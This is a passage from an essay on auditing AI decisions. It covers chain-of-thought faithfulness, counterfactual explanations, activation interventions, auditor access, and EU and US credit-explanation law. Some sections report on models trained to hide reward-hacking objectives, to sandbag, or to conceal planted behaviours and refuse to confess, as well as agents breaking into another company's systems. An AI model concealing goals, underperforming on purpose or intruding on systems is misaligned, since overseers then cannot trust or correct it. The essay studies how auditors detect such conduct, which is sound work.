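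Macar and colleagues' experiment on hints supports part of this. They found 40 questions on which a professor's hint raised a model's rate of choosing the hinted answer by at least 10 points, and for each question chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint and gave the model the question with the first sentence of that chain of thought, then the first two, and so on, sampling 100 continuations each time. The rate of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. With the hint present, the model also wrote "Wait", a word that often comes before it reconsiders, 30 per cent less often. They call this "nudged reasoning". The hint influenced the answer through the written steps, so a reader could follow how the model reached its answer but not see why each step leaned that way.

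### Faithful or only consistent

A more basic objection is that no test of this kind measures faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, point out that every such test changes an input and compares outputs, and that an explanation is itself an output. The tests can therefore show only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, which Parcalabescu and Frank call self-consistency. They hold that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since the parts of a network that produce its answers could differ from the parts that produce its explanations.

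Parcalabescu and Frank were also the first to compare the existing tests side by side, on eleven models and five tasks. On one task, between 1 and 65 per cent of Llama 2 7B's explanations passed, depending on the test. GPT-2, the weakest of the eleven models, scored 100 per cent on the hint test and 0 per cent on a test that cut its reasoning short. Its answers hardly changed whatever was in the prompt, so the hint had no influence for its explanations to leave out. Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a measure that compares how much each word of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. They say that this too measures self-consistency.

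Their argument about faithfulness applies the argument from functionally equivalent models to what a model writes about itself, and it is right for claims about mechanism. But many reasons models give are not about the steps of their computation. "I refused because her savings were too small" implies that the decision depended on her savings, which an auditor can check from outside. For a reason of this kind, an applicant would mostly want to know whether the model's words match its behaviour.

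Zaman and Srivastava's point about omission also casts doubt on the other half of the claim, that a faithful explainer has to pass a self-consistency test. A chain of thought that gives three true reasons and leaves out a fourth fails the hint test. The conflict goes away if omissions don't count as inconsistencies, but then the hint test doesn't measure self-consistency very well either.

Another reply is to alter the model itself. Zaman and Srivastava used a method that trains a model to forget one step of its written reasoning and then checks whether its answer changes. Among the chains of thought that omitted a hint and could be tested this way, at least half for Llama 3.2 3B contained a step whose removal changed the answer, though the share was lower for Gemma. This meets some of Parcalabescu and Frank's demand, because it changes the weights. It shows that the model's stored knowledge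 links the step to the answer, but not that the model took that step in reaching it. In a more practical reply, Bowen Baker and colleagues argued in 2025 that a chain of thought can help people catch bad behaviour even if it doesn't mirror the computation, so long as the two are closely enough related. That may be enough for a supervisor, but it doesn't justify treating the text as a record of how the model reached its answer.

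### Asking a model for its own counterfactuals

An applicant could also ask the third bank's model what would have had to be different for it to approve the application. The reply would look just like the first bank's letter, but a language model that answers directly is predicting its own behaviour without having tried any other inputs.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested how good these predictions are. They avoided having to measure the distance between texts by turning each row of a small table of numbers into a sentence. In one task, the model predicted from a person's age and education whether the person earned more than $50,000. With 80 possible ages and 24 levels of education, there were 1,920 possible people, and they tested the model on all of them. They did the same with 1,600 houses and 1,936 heart patients. They therefore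 knew each model's whole decision boundary and could find the true nearest counterfactual for every case.

They then asked seven models to revise each case so that the decision would change. They submitted each revised case in a new conversation, where the model could not see its earlier answer, and counted the counterfactual as valid if the decision changed. For each valid counterfactual, they measured how much further it lay from the original than the nearest valid one did, as a fraction of the greatest distance in the table.

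The models did well on validity when Mayne and colleagues simply asked for a counterfactual, averaging 97 per cent on the income task. OpenAI's o3 got every one right on all three tasks, but its counterfactuals overshot by 16 per cent of the greatest distance for incomes, 42 per cent for houses and 50 per cent for heart patients. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it gave the largest house in the table 46 per cent of the time, with the most floors, bathrooms and bedrooms allowed. Such an answer is true but reveals almost nothing about where the boundary lies, just as the second bank's applicant, who needed an income of £54,000, would learn almost nothing from being told that she would have got the loan on a million.

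When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would flip the prediction, the models often suggested too small a change. On the income task, most answers stopped short of the boundary, and average validity fell from 97 to 36 per cent. The valid answers were now very close to the boundary. The same applicant might be told that £50,000 would be enough, get a rise to that amount, apply again and be refused again. Across all models and tasks, the models named the true nearest counterfactual 15 per cent of the time, up from 3 per cent without the instruction, and no model exceeded 32 per cent on any task.

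Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of the failures. If the decision boundary moved with the wording of the question, no fixed answer could be right. But when they reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91 per cent of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. The reasoning models could also work out distances, since they picked the nearest of four cases at least 98 per cent of the time. The researchers then read 30 chains of thought from a version of DeepSeek-R1. It never tried to predict its own answer for the revised case, and it often wrote as if another model had made the decisions. Telling it to make such predictions raised its validity on the house task only from 21 to 23 per cent.

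They suggest that training gives models little reason to learn about their own behaviour, since it rewards them for predicting text and solving problems, not for forecasting what they would say in another conversation. The seven models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the more capable models did not consistently outperform the weaker ones, and the tasks had at most four inputs, while a letter to a bank has no fixed number. Until someone shows otherwise, a model's own counterfactual is a guess about its decision function, and the applicant should submit the changed letter several times before relying on the counterfactual.

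## Checking a claim about mechanism inside the model

To find out which internal variable produced a decision, an auditor has to change the variable itself, because neither an edited letter nor the model's own account of its decision can show this. The auditor can do this with an interchange intervention, which swaps activations, as He and colleagues did in their networks. This is still a counterfactual test, but it tests what the bank would have decided if the model had estimated the applicant's ethnic group differently and her application had stayed the same.

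### Swapping the group estimate

Suppose the bank has built model C as a small neural network and given an auditor the weights, so he can run it and pause it partway. The network's units have no labels, but he suspects that one of them holds the group estimate.

The auditor picks two applicants. The first has an income of 46, savings of 8 and a flagged postcode, and she scores 52. The second has an income of 40, savings of 5 and an unflagged postcode, and he scores 50. The bank refuses both. The auditor runs the second application and records the unit's activation. Then he runs the first application again, replaces the unit's activation with the recorded one, and lets the network finish. If the unit holds the group estimate, the network will no longer treat the first applicant as a member of the group, so it will take off no points, give her 62 and approve the loan.

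He chose two refused applicants so that an approval would be hard to explain in any other way. The table lists the swap's result for each of several things the unit might hold.

| What the unit holds | First applicant's score after the swap | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The group estimate | 46 + 16 = 62 | Loan |
| Points for income | 40 + 16 − 10 = 46 | Refusal |
| Points for savings | 46 + 10 − 10 = 46 | Refusal |
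| The final score | 50 | Refusal |
| Nothing the network uses | 52 | Refusal |

If the second applicant had been someone the bank approves, a unit holding the final score would also have produced a loan.

If the network approves her, then by Woodward's test the unit's activation was a cause of the refusal. The auditor could not have established this from any set of applications. But they still don't know that the unit stands for ethnic group. A unit that only copied the postcode flag would have passed the same test, because the flag and the estimate always go together in this version of model C.

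He can tell the two possibilities apart in the version that also uses surnames. For the second applicant, he now picks a man with the same income of 40 and savings of 5 who also lives in a flagged postcode, but whose surname lowers the estimate to 29 per cent. The first applicant's surname is equally common inside and outside the group, so her estimate stays at 80 per cent. If the unit only copied the postcode flag, it would have the same value for both applicants, and swapping it would change nothing. If the swap still gets her the loan, the unit responds to surnames as well as postcodes, as a group estimate would.

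If the network still refuses her, the auditor has refuted the claim that this unit alone carries the estimate, but not the claim that the network makes an estimate. Two units might carry it, each taking five points off her score. Swapping one would raise it to 57, which is still too low, and swapping both would raise it to 62.

One pair of applicants is also a small sample. Researchers usually repeat the swap for many pairs and report the share in which the network's output matches the prediction, called interchange intervention accuracy. There are about 416 million ordered pairs of possible applications to model C, so the auditor would have to sample. In a random sample, about half the pairs would have the same flag, and removing the deduction changes the decision for only 330 of the 10,201 combinations of income and savings. The output would therefore match his prediction in more than 98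 per cent of pairs even if the unit he swapped did nothing. A high score is good evidence only if the hypothesis predicts a changed decision in many of the pairs.

### Reading a variable without changing it

A less demanding method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes how probes became popular between 2016 and 2019. Researchers used them to find out whether a layer's activations contained information such as sentence length or a word's grammatical category. The survey cautions readers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of such information.

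A probe can succeed even when the model never estimates the variable. Model A doesn't estimate anyone's ethnic group, but its activations include the flag, so a probe trained on them could pick out without error the people whom the original model C would record as members. A probe can also find a variable that has no effect on the model's decisions. If the bank's network estimated ethnic group only for a yearly fairness report, a probe would find the estimate, but swapping it would not change any decisions.

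A probe that finds nothing can be more informative. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) gives the example of an auditor who worries that a language model panders to its users' politics. He could compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but he could never try every conversation. If no classifier could predict a user's politics from the model's activations, he would have stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander in this way. How much stronger depends on the classifiers tried, since weak ones might miss information that the model can use.

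### Several accounts that pass the same tests

Even a perfect score on interchange interventions may not single out one mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One, with two hidden layers of three units each, had learned to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs was 1. There are many ways to compute this, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking whether the first is 1 without the second or the second without the first.

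They tried two such methods and looked for groups of units whose activations could stand for each method's intermediate steps. They found 159 matches between a method and the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each method. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its output on their own. They found 85 perfect circuits in the same network and an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of each. Most of these accounts contradict one another, because they describe different steps or place the same steps in different units.

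The problem got worse as the networks grew. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers went from two units to five. The number fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, though only up to four tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are nothing like a large language model, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers.

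They also ask whether it matters that more than one account fits. An account that correctly predicts what an intervention will do is useful even if another account predicts it equally well. The auditor of model C doesn't need a unique account. If every account that passes his tests includes an estimate of ethnic group, he can report that the network makes this estimate and leave open how. Having several accounts would be a problem for him only if some of the accounts that pass left the estimate out.

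Sun and Toneva suggest a way to compare two models without first explaining how either one works. They make variants of each model by altering only parts that play no role in the task, so the variants should still work in the same way. Then they check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. A score of 1 means the check can't distinguish the two models, and a score near 0 means it nearly always can. Among their hand-written programs for checking lists of numbers, the four that sort the list scored 0.43 on average against one another, and 0.01 against the two that count. A bank could use the score to check whether a retrained model still works like the old one, but not whether either model estimates ethnic group.

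Swapping activations can mislead. In the version of model C without surnames, a flagged postcode never occurs together with an estimate of 10 per cent, but the auditor's swap created that combination. In a trained network, this might activate a pathway that is dormant in normal use, and the auditor would then describe a mechanism that played no part in the bank's real decisions. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 against one popular method of searching for variables. Its defenders replied in part that the method still let them predict and control what the network did. That reply suits an engineer who wants to change a model better than an auditor who has to explain why it refused someone last year.

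All these experiments assume that the auditor can change activations. If a company lets the auditor only read them, the auditor can train probes but can't make swaps. If the recordings omit some units, very different mechanisms may fit the data, as He and colleagues show with a four-unit network.

### The dispute over access

Whether auditors should get this kind of access has been in dispute since at least 2024, when two papers with nearly opposite emphases appeared. Casper and colleagues distinguished black-box access from white-box access, which lets an auditor see and use everything in the model, including its weights and activations. Grey-box access falls in between and might, for example, let an auditor see the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers. They added "outside-the-box" access to information such as the training data, the source code and the results of the company's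 own tests.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that an auditor who can only query a model sees only the failures his questions happen to bring out, because there are too many possible inputs to try. He can't examine the parts of a system separately, so he may not know whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. With access to the weights, an auditor can use gradients to find inputs that make the model fail, which is usually much more efficient than guessing. He can also fine-tune the model briefly to see whether abilities that the developer tried to remove come back.

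They argue that many black-box methods for producing counterfactual explanations mislead because the methods don't reliably identify causal relationships between inputs and outputs. This is a fair criticism of methods that leave out important inputs or guess at how much each one matters. But a counterfactual that the auditor has confirmed does identify a cause, and access to the weights would not make that any more certain.

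Cen and Alur reached a different conclusion by comparing the things a company could show an auditor. An auditor can learn little about how a particular model behaves from its training data and methods, because the same data and methods can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. Queries to the finished model give evidence about the system that people will use. Cen and Alur therefore hold that every auditor should have at least black-box access. They add that this access exposes fewer trade secrets and less private data, and that it allows tests of situations that have not yet arisen. The same audit works on any model with the same kinds of input and output. If the bank retrained model C, an auditor could submit his old applications again, but the unit he had swapped might no longer exist.

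They also claim that the results of a black-box audit are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, unlike an audit of human recruiters, who can lie about whom they would hire. The guarantee holds only if the company answers the auditor's queries with the model it actually uses and that model behaves the same way when it is being tested.

Black-box access can be both necessary and insufficient, so the two positions are closer than they look. Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box audits can't reveal developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice, and may not provide what someone needs for legal redress. The remaining dispute is over how often auditors should get more access. Cen and Alur think full access is often unnecessary, partly because nobody can tailor a large-scale auditing scheme to the inner workings of every system. Casper and colleagues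 think the risks of giving more access are manageable. A company could run an auditor's analyses on its own servers without handing over the weights, or let the auditor work on its premises under a confidentiality agreement, as inspectors and financial auditors do in other industries.

### What auditors have been given

Outside auditors' access to models has improved slowly. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reported that they generally had only black-box access before release. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that most outside assessments still relied on public information and products. They proposed four levels of assurance, each with more access and less reliance on the company's word than the one before. They placed the best current practice at the first level. They thought the top two levels were not yet feasible, including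 the one at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

Investigators who arrive after something has gone wrong may have less access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats black-box access as typical for outside regulators and response teams, who depend on the model's owner for anything more. In 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, so for that model they lacked even the minimum access Cen and Alur had called for.

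Cen and two other researchers also wrote that 2026 paper, which tries to measure the effects of access rather than argue about them. They trained small networks to act as auditors and varied the number of queries, the size of the auditor, and how much of the audited model it could see. In one task, the auditor had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries and a larger auditor helped, but seeing inside the classifier hardly did. This is what one would expect, since the gap is a property of the classifier's outputs.

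In another task, the developer sometimes cheated by returning the classifier's response to a different input than the auditor submitted. Goyal and colleagues scored auditors by how reliably they ranked a dishonest response above an honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Auditors who saw only the yes-or-no prediction scored 0.5 however many queries they made. The auditors' average rose by 0.08 when they also saw the raw score behind the prediction, and by about another 0.11 when they saw all three hidden layers. The activations in this experiment were real, but came from the substituted input. A developer who also made up activations would be harder to catch, though Goyal and colleagues expect that several consistent layers would be harder to fake.

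The last task was to detect lies told by four large language models. The auditors were probes trained on one kind of lie, in which the prompt told the model to deceive. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, they averaged 0.90. With one hidden layer, they did slightly better than that from only 100 transcripts, and reached 0.98 from 3,000. On other kinds of lie, the average for auditors with full access and all the transcripts fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind, access to the hidden layers made the results worse. The probes may have partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie, which would be missing when a model lies for some other reason.

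### Searching for planted objectives

Another way to measure the value of access is to plant something in a model and see who can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to conceal that objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and the training data uncovered the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. This is weak evidence for Casper's side, because only one team was limited to queries and the comparison can't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. In a similar experiment that year, querying was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

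Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks, ran a much larger comparison in *AuditBench* (2026). They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the versions learned the behaviour from sample conversations and half from invented documents that described it. They also trained every version not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour at the end of each investigation.

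With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 52 and 58 per cent. All three were black-box tools in which another model wrote a varied set of prompts. One forced the audited model to begin its reply with chosen words, one made it write the user's next message, and one had it continue a plain text outside any conversation. Tools that used activations raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training, these tools made the investigator perform slightly worse than it did with conversation alone.

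Part of the reason is that the investigator used its tools badly. One model had learned to cheat at impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. A tool that splits activations into patterns people can label found patterns related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Its score therefore reflects both how much evidence the tool provided and how well the investigator used it. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same activations.

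The investigator also had more access than "black-box" suggests. The three best tools use only input and output text, but an ordinary customer often can't make a model write the user's side of a conversation. A team limited to a company's standard interface, as in the earlier game, may have less to work with.

How much an auditor can learn by querying a model also depends on how much the model's outputs reveal. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in a set of models and had an automated auditor look for them. The more often a model's outputs stated its bias, the more often the auditor succeeded with black-box tools (a correlation of 0.79). An auditor can't know in advance whether a given model's outputs will state its biases.

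Sheshadri and colleagues counted an investigation as a success if one of the ten guesses described the planted behaviour. Their results are good evidence that clever querying can find behaviours the investigator wasn't told about, but not that it can establish a mechanism, because the investigator never had to explain how a model produced the behaviour. Under the same rules, an investigator who guessed that model C penalises people in flagged postcodes would have succeeded without finding out that the model estimates their ethnic group.

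## What an audit report or a legal explanation may say

Suppose the second bank's auditor has finished his tests and has to write his report. A sentence is safe if it would be true of every model that could have given him the same results. When he has only sampled the applications, it should be true of every model that had a reasonable chance of giving those results. The table applies this to the bank's loan decisions. (The count in the last row is invented.)

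| What he did | What the report may say | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted the refused applicant's data at incomes of £40,000 and £54,000 | "With an income of £54,000 and nothing else changed, she would have got the loan." | "Her income was the only reason for the refusal." |
| Resubmitted her application once, with an unflagged postcode | "Changing only her postcode did not reverse the refusal." | "The model ignores race." |
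| Tried incomes from zero upwards, with and without the flag (100 queries) | "Changing the postcode lowers the income this applicant needs by £10,000." | "The flag costs every applicant £10,000 of income." |
| Submitted all 20,402 possible applications | "The flag turns 330 approvals into refusals and never helps an applicant." | "The model reasons about ethnicity." |
| Submitted 3,000 past applications chosen at random, which all matched the recovered rule | "We are 95 per cent confident that the model departs from this rule in less than about 0.1 per cent of applications like these." | "The model works by applying this rule." |
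| Swapped one unit's activation between applicants with different surnames | "In 47 of 50 pairs, the decision changed as it would if this unit held an estimate of ethnic group." | "The bank set out to discriminate." |

The statement about £10,000 takes 100 queries because "needs" implies that no lower income would be approved. Trying every whole thousand from zero to the first approval takes 55 queries with the flag and 45 without it. The auditor could use far fewer by repeatedly halving the interval, but would then have to state the assumption that the decision changes only once as income rises. Even then, the finding applies only to someone with her savings. An applicant with savings of £35,000 gets the loan with no income at all, with or without the flag.

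One unchanged decision can't show that the model ignores race. The auditor may report that the application form has no box for race. If he has population figures, he may add that one ethnic group is far more common in flagged postcodes than elsewhere. Even after submitting every possible application, he can't conclude that the model reasons about ethnicity or that it doesn't, because models A and C give the same answers. He can write that the decisions fit both a model that estimates ethnic group and one that doesn't, and that he would need access to the model's internals or the bank's records to tell which kind the bank uses.

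### What has to accompany a finding

A reader can't judge any of these sentences without knowing how the auditor reached them. Each finding needs:

- The features he varied and the ones he held fixed. A test that never changes the postcode can't find that it matters.
- The distance, if anyone searched for the nearest counterfactual. It affects which features the search reports.
- The range of inputs and the steps between them.
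- The number of queries, how he chose them, and how often he repeated each one if the answers vary. He should include the edits that had no effect.
- The kind of access, including whether he saw scores or only decisions, and who ran the model.
- The version of the model, the date, and any evidence that this version made the decision in question. For a language model, he also needs to give the prompt around the application, which made a large difference in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests.

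An entry for the finding about £10,000 might read:

> On 4 May we submitted 100 applications to version 7 of the model through the bank's test interface, which returned only yes or no. Savings were £8,000 in every application. We raised income from zero in steps of £1,000 until the first approval, once with a flagged postcode and once with an unflagged one. The lowest approved income was £54,000 with the flagged postcode and £44,000 with the unflagged one. We did not search for a nearest counterfactual, and we did not test other savings or higher incomes. The bank told us that version 7 made the original decision, but we could not check this.

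Günther and colleagues' explanation cards would give an applicant some of the same information, but the letter sent to her can't include all of it. The law sets the minimum the letter must contain.

### The European right to an explanation

When a computer alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h). Under Article 22(3), she can also ask for a human to intervene, give her view and contest the decision. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues wrote that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation, but the EU's highest court disagreed in February 2025, in case C-203/22.

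A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information she received suggested that her credit was very good, yet the assessment the operator used had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

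In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the applicant had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company had to give it in a concise and intelligible form, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court added that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

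That is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not say that any true counterfactual is enough. It left the decision to the Austrian court, and its remark concerns whether an explanation is transparent and intelligible. The Court also required that the customer be able to understand which of her data the company had used. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used".

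Suppose the second bank lent in the EU and made its decisions without human involvement. A letter telling the applicant only that she could have got the loan with an income of £54,000 would probably not be enough, because she could not tell from it that the bank had used her postcode. The bank would have a better case if it added that she could instead have got the loan with savings of £15,000, and that in an unflagged postcode she would have needed an income of only £44,000.

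The Court also speaks of a right to an explanation of "the mechanism involved", but it can't mean mechanism in the strict sense used here, because it rejects a detailed account of the steps. A bank doesn't have to tell an applicant whether its program adds by counting or in columns. Model C is a harder case because it guesses her ethnic group and takes off ten points for it. That looks like a principle the bank actually applied, and a letter that would be equally true of model A leaves it out. The GDPR also forbids basing such decisions on certain sensitive data, including ethnic origin, except in limited circumstances. If an estimate of ethnic origin counts as sensitive data, the bank could be breaking the law by using model C but not by using model A, even though both make the same decisions. The judgment doesn't address this.

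The word "actually" also matters, because a counterfactual based on the equal weighting the Austrian company described could have been true of that calculation but false of the one used to refuse the customer a contract. The Court held that the company had to explain the difference between the two results.

The Austrian court also wanted the customer to be able to check the explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, his opinion as the Court's adviser on the case, Richard de la Tour (2024) reports that a court-appointed expert had asked for the mathematical formula and details of at least 25 comparable assessments. If 25 cases chosen at random all fitted the company's account, a checker could be 95 per cent confident only that the account failed in less than about 11 per cent of cases. A sample of that size could expose a completely false account but would probably miss a rare exception.

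The company argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this argument must give the protected information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't set a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets. The customer may therefore get only counterfactuals, even if a judge has seen the formula behind them.

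A lender can't necessarily avoid these rules by buying its scores from another company. Richard de la Tour notes that, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated producing a score as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision that an organisation made about them using the output of a high-risk AI system. The explanation covers the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

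Günther and colleagues point out that the duty falls on the organisation using the system and applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right. A refused applicant would therefore mainly rely on the GDPR if the decision was fully automated, and on Article 86 if a loan officer made the final decision.

It is less clear when she can start using Article 86. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. An amendment adopted that year moved the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, but Article 86 is outside the chapter that sets those requirements. It therefore appears to be in force already. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and a bank could argue that no credit model has that status until December 2027.

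A counterfactual alone would not satisfy Article 86. It describes what the model would have produced, but the applicant is entitled to know what part the model played in the decision. If the officer overrules the model in a tenth of cases, an income of £54,000 might change the model's output to an approval and still not get her the loan. The letter would have to say how the officer used the score and what else he considered. A counterfactual could then help explain the "main elements" of the decision, provided it included the postcode.

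### Principal reasons in the United States

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused credit applicant to a statement of the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Under the official commentary, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, but can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason.

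The commentary describes two ways of choosing the reasons but requires neither. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. Suppose people who just passed at the second bank averaged 46 points for income and 18 for savings, and lost an average of 2 for postcode. Suppose also that all applicants averaged 38 for income and 24 for savings, and lost an average of 4 for postcode.

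| Factor | Her points | Shortfall against those who just passed | Shortfall against all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 6 | none (2 above) |
| Savings | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| Postcode | −10 | 8 | 6 |

The first method ranks postcode highest and the second ranks savings highest. If the savings of the bank's customers varied little, the nearest counterfactual it could send her would mention only income, which one method ranks second and the other doesn't count as a reason. The counterfactual would tell her how much income she needed, which the regulation doesn't require, and might omit a principal reason that the bank must state. A counterfactual can accompany the statement of reasons but shouldn't replace it.

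In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, issued a circular on lenders that use complex algorithms. Under the circular, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault, a lender can't excuse a failure to comply by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists this circular, and a later one on using the agency's sample forms for refusals, as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

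The withdrawal did not change lenders' duties, because the circulars only interpreted the regulation. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) notes that the CFPB withdrew 67 documents together, as part of a general policy against issuing guidance, and did not question their content. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, the withdrawals are not necessarily final. A lender that can't work out why its model refused an applicant must still give her specific reasons, but it can't look to current CFPB guidance for how that duty applies to a complex model.

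### Discrimination by treatment and by effect

American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating someone worse because of race or another protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which is harming one group more, without adequate justification, through a rule that looks neutral. To measure a disparate impact, the auditor mainly needs the decisions and the applicants' ethnic groups. Suppose 1,000 people apply from flagged postcodes and 1,000 from elsewhere, and the bank approves 50 per cent of the first set and 60 per cent of the second, whatever their group. If the group makes up 80 per cent of the first set and 10 per cent of the second, as before, 460 of its 900 members get a loan, or 51 per cent. Of the other 1,100 applicants, 640 get one, or 58 per cent. These figures are the same under models A and C. The auditor can test whether the flag causes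 the gap by resubmitting every application without it. The bank might defend the flag by showing that it predicts who will repay, but that evidence would come from its loan records, not the model's internal steps.

Whether a decision counts as disparate treatment can depend on how the model reached it. A lawyer might call model C's deduction for an estimated ethnic group disparate treatment, but model A's deduction for a postcode at most disparate impact, so queries alone could not settle the case.

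Arguably, though, behaviour is often enough to prove disparate treatment. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 employment case, the US Supreme Court described the usual test of whether something caused a decision, which is to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. An auditor can do this when race, or a name that suggests it, is part of the input. If the version of model C that uses surnames approves a woman under one surname and refuses her under another, the auditor has strong evidence without looking inside the model. But a test that finds no difference doesn't clear the bank, and in the version that uses only postcodes, the auditor can change only the postcode.

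I think the evidence of what the bank intended would be in its emails and design documents, not in the model's internal steps. If a manager drew up the list of flagged postcodes to keep out one ethnic group, the bank discriminated intentionally, even though model A contains no estimate of anyone's group. A trained network, on the other hand, might form such an estimate without anyone at the bank wanting or knowing about it. The internal steps are still relevant, because a bank that learns its model penalises people for an estimated ethnic group and keeps using it can no longer say it didn't know.

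The distinction became more important in 2026. Regulation B had long included an "effects test", which covered neutral practices that did disproportionate harm, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that on 22 April the CFPB published a rule removing the test from 21 July. The agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* (2026) says the change shifts lenders' risk from statistical outcomes to how they make and document decisions.

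Under the CFPB's reading, the auditor's gap of 51 to 58 per cent would not by itself violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. To show a violation, he would need the kinds of evidence that queries are least able to provide. Consumer advocates reject that reading. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* argues that it contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, the courts and regulators, and notes that the effects test had been in Regulation B since 1977. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under a separate law, the Fair Housing Act, so an American auditor of mortgage decisions still has reason to report the gap.
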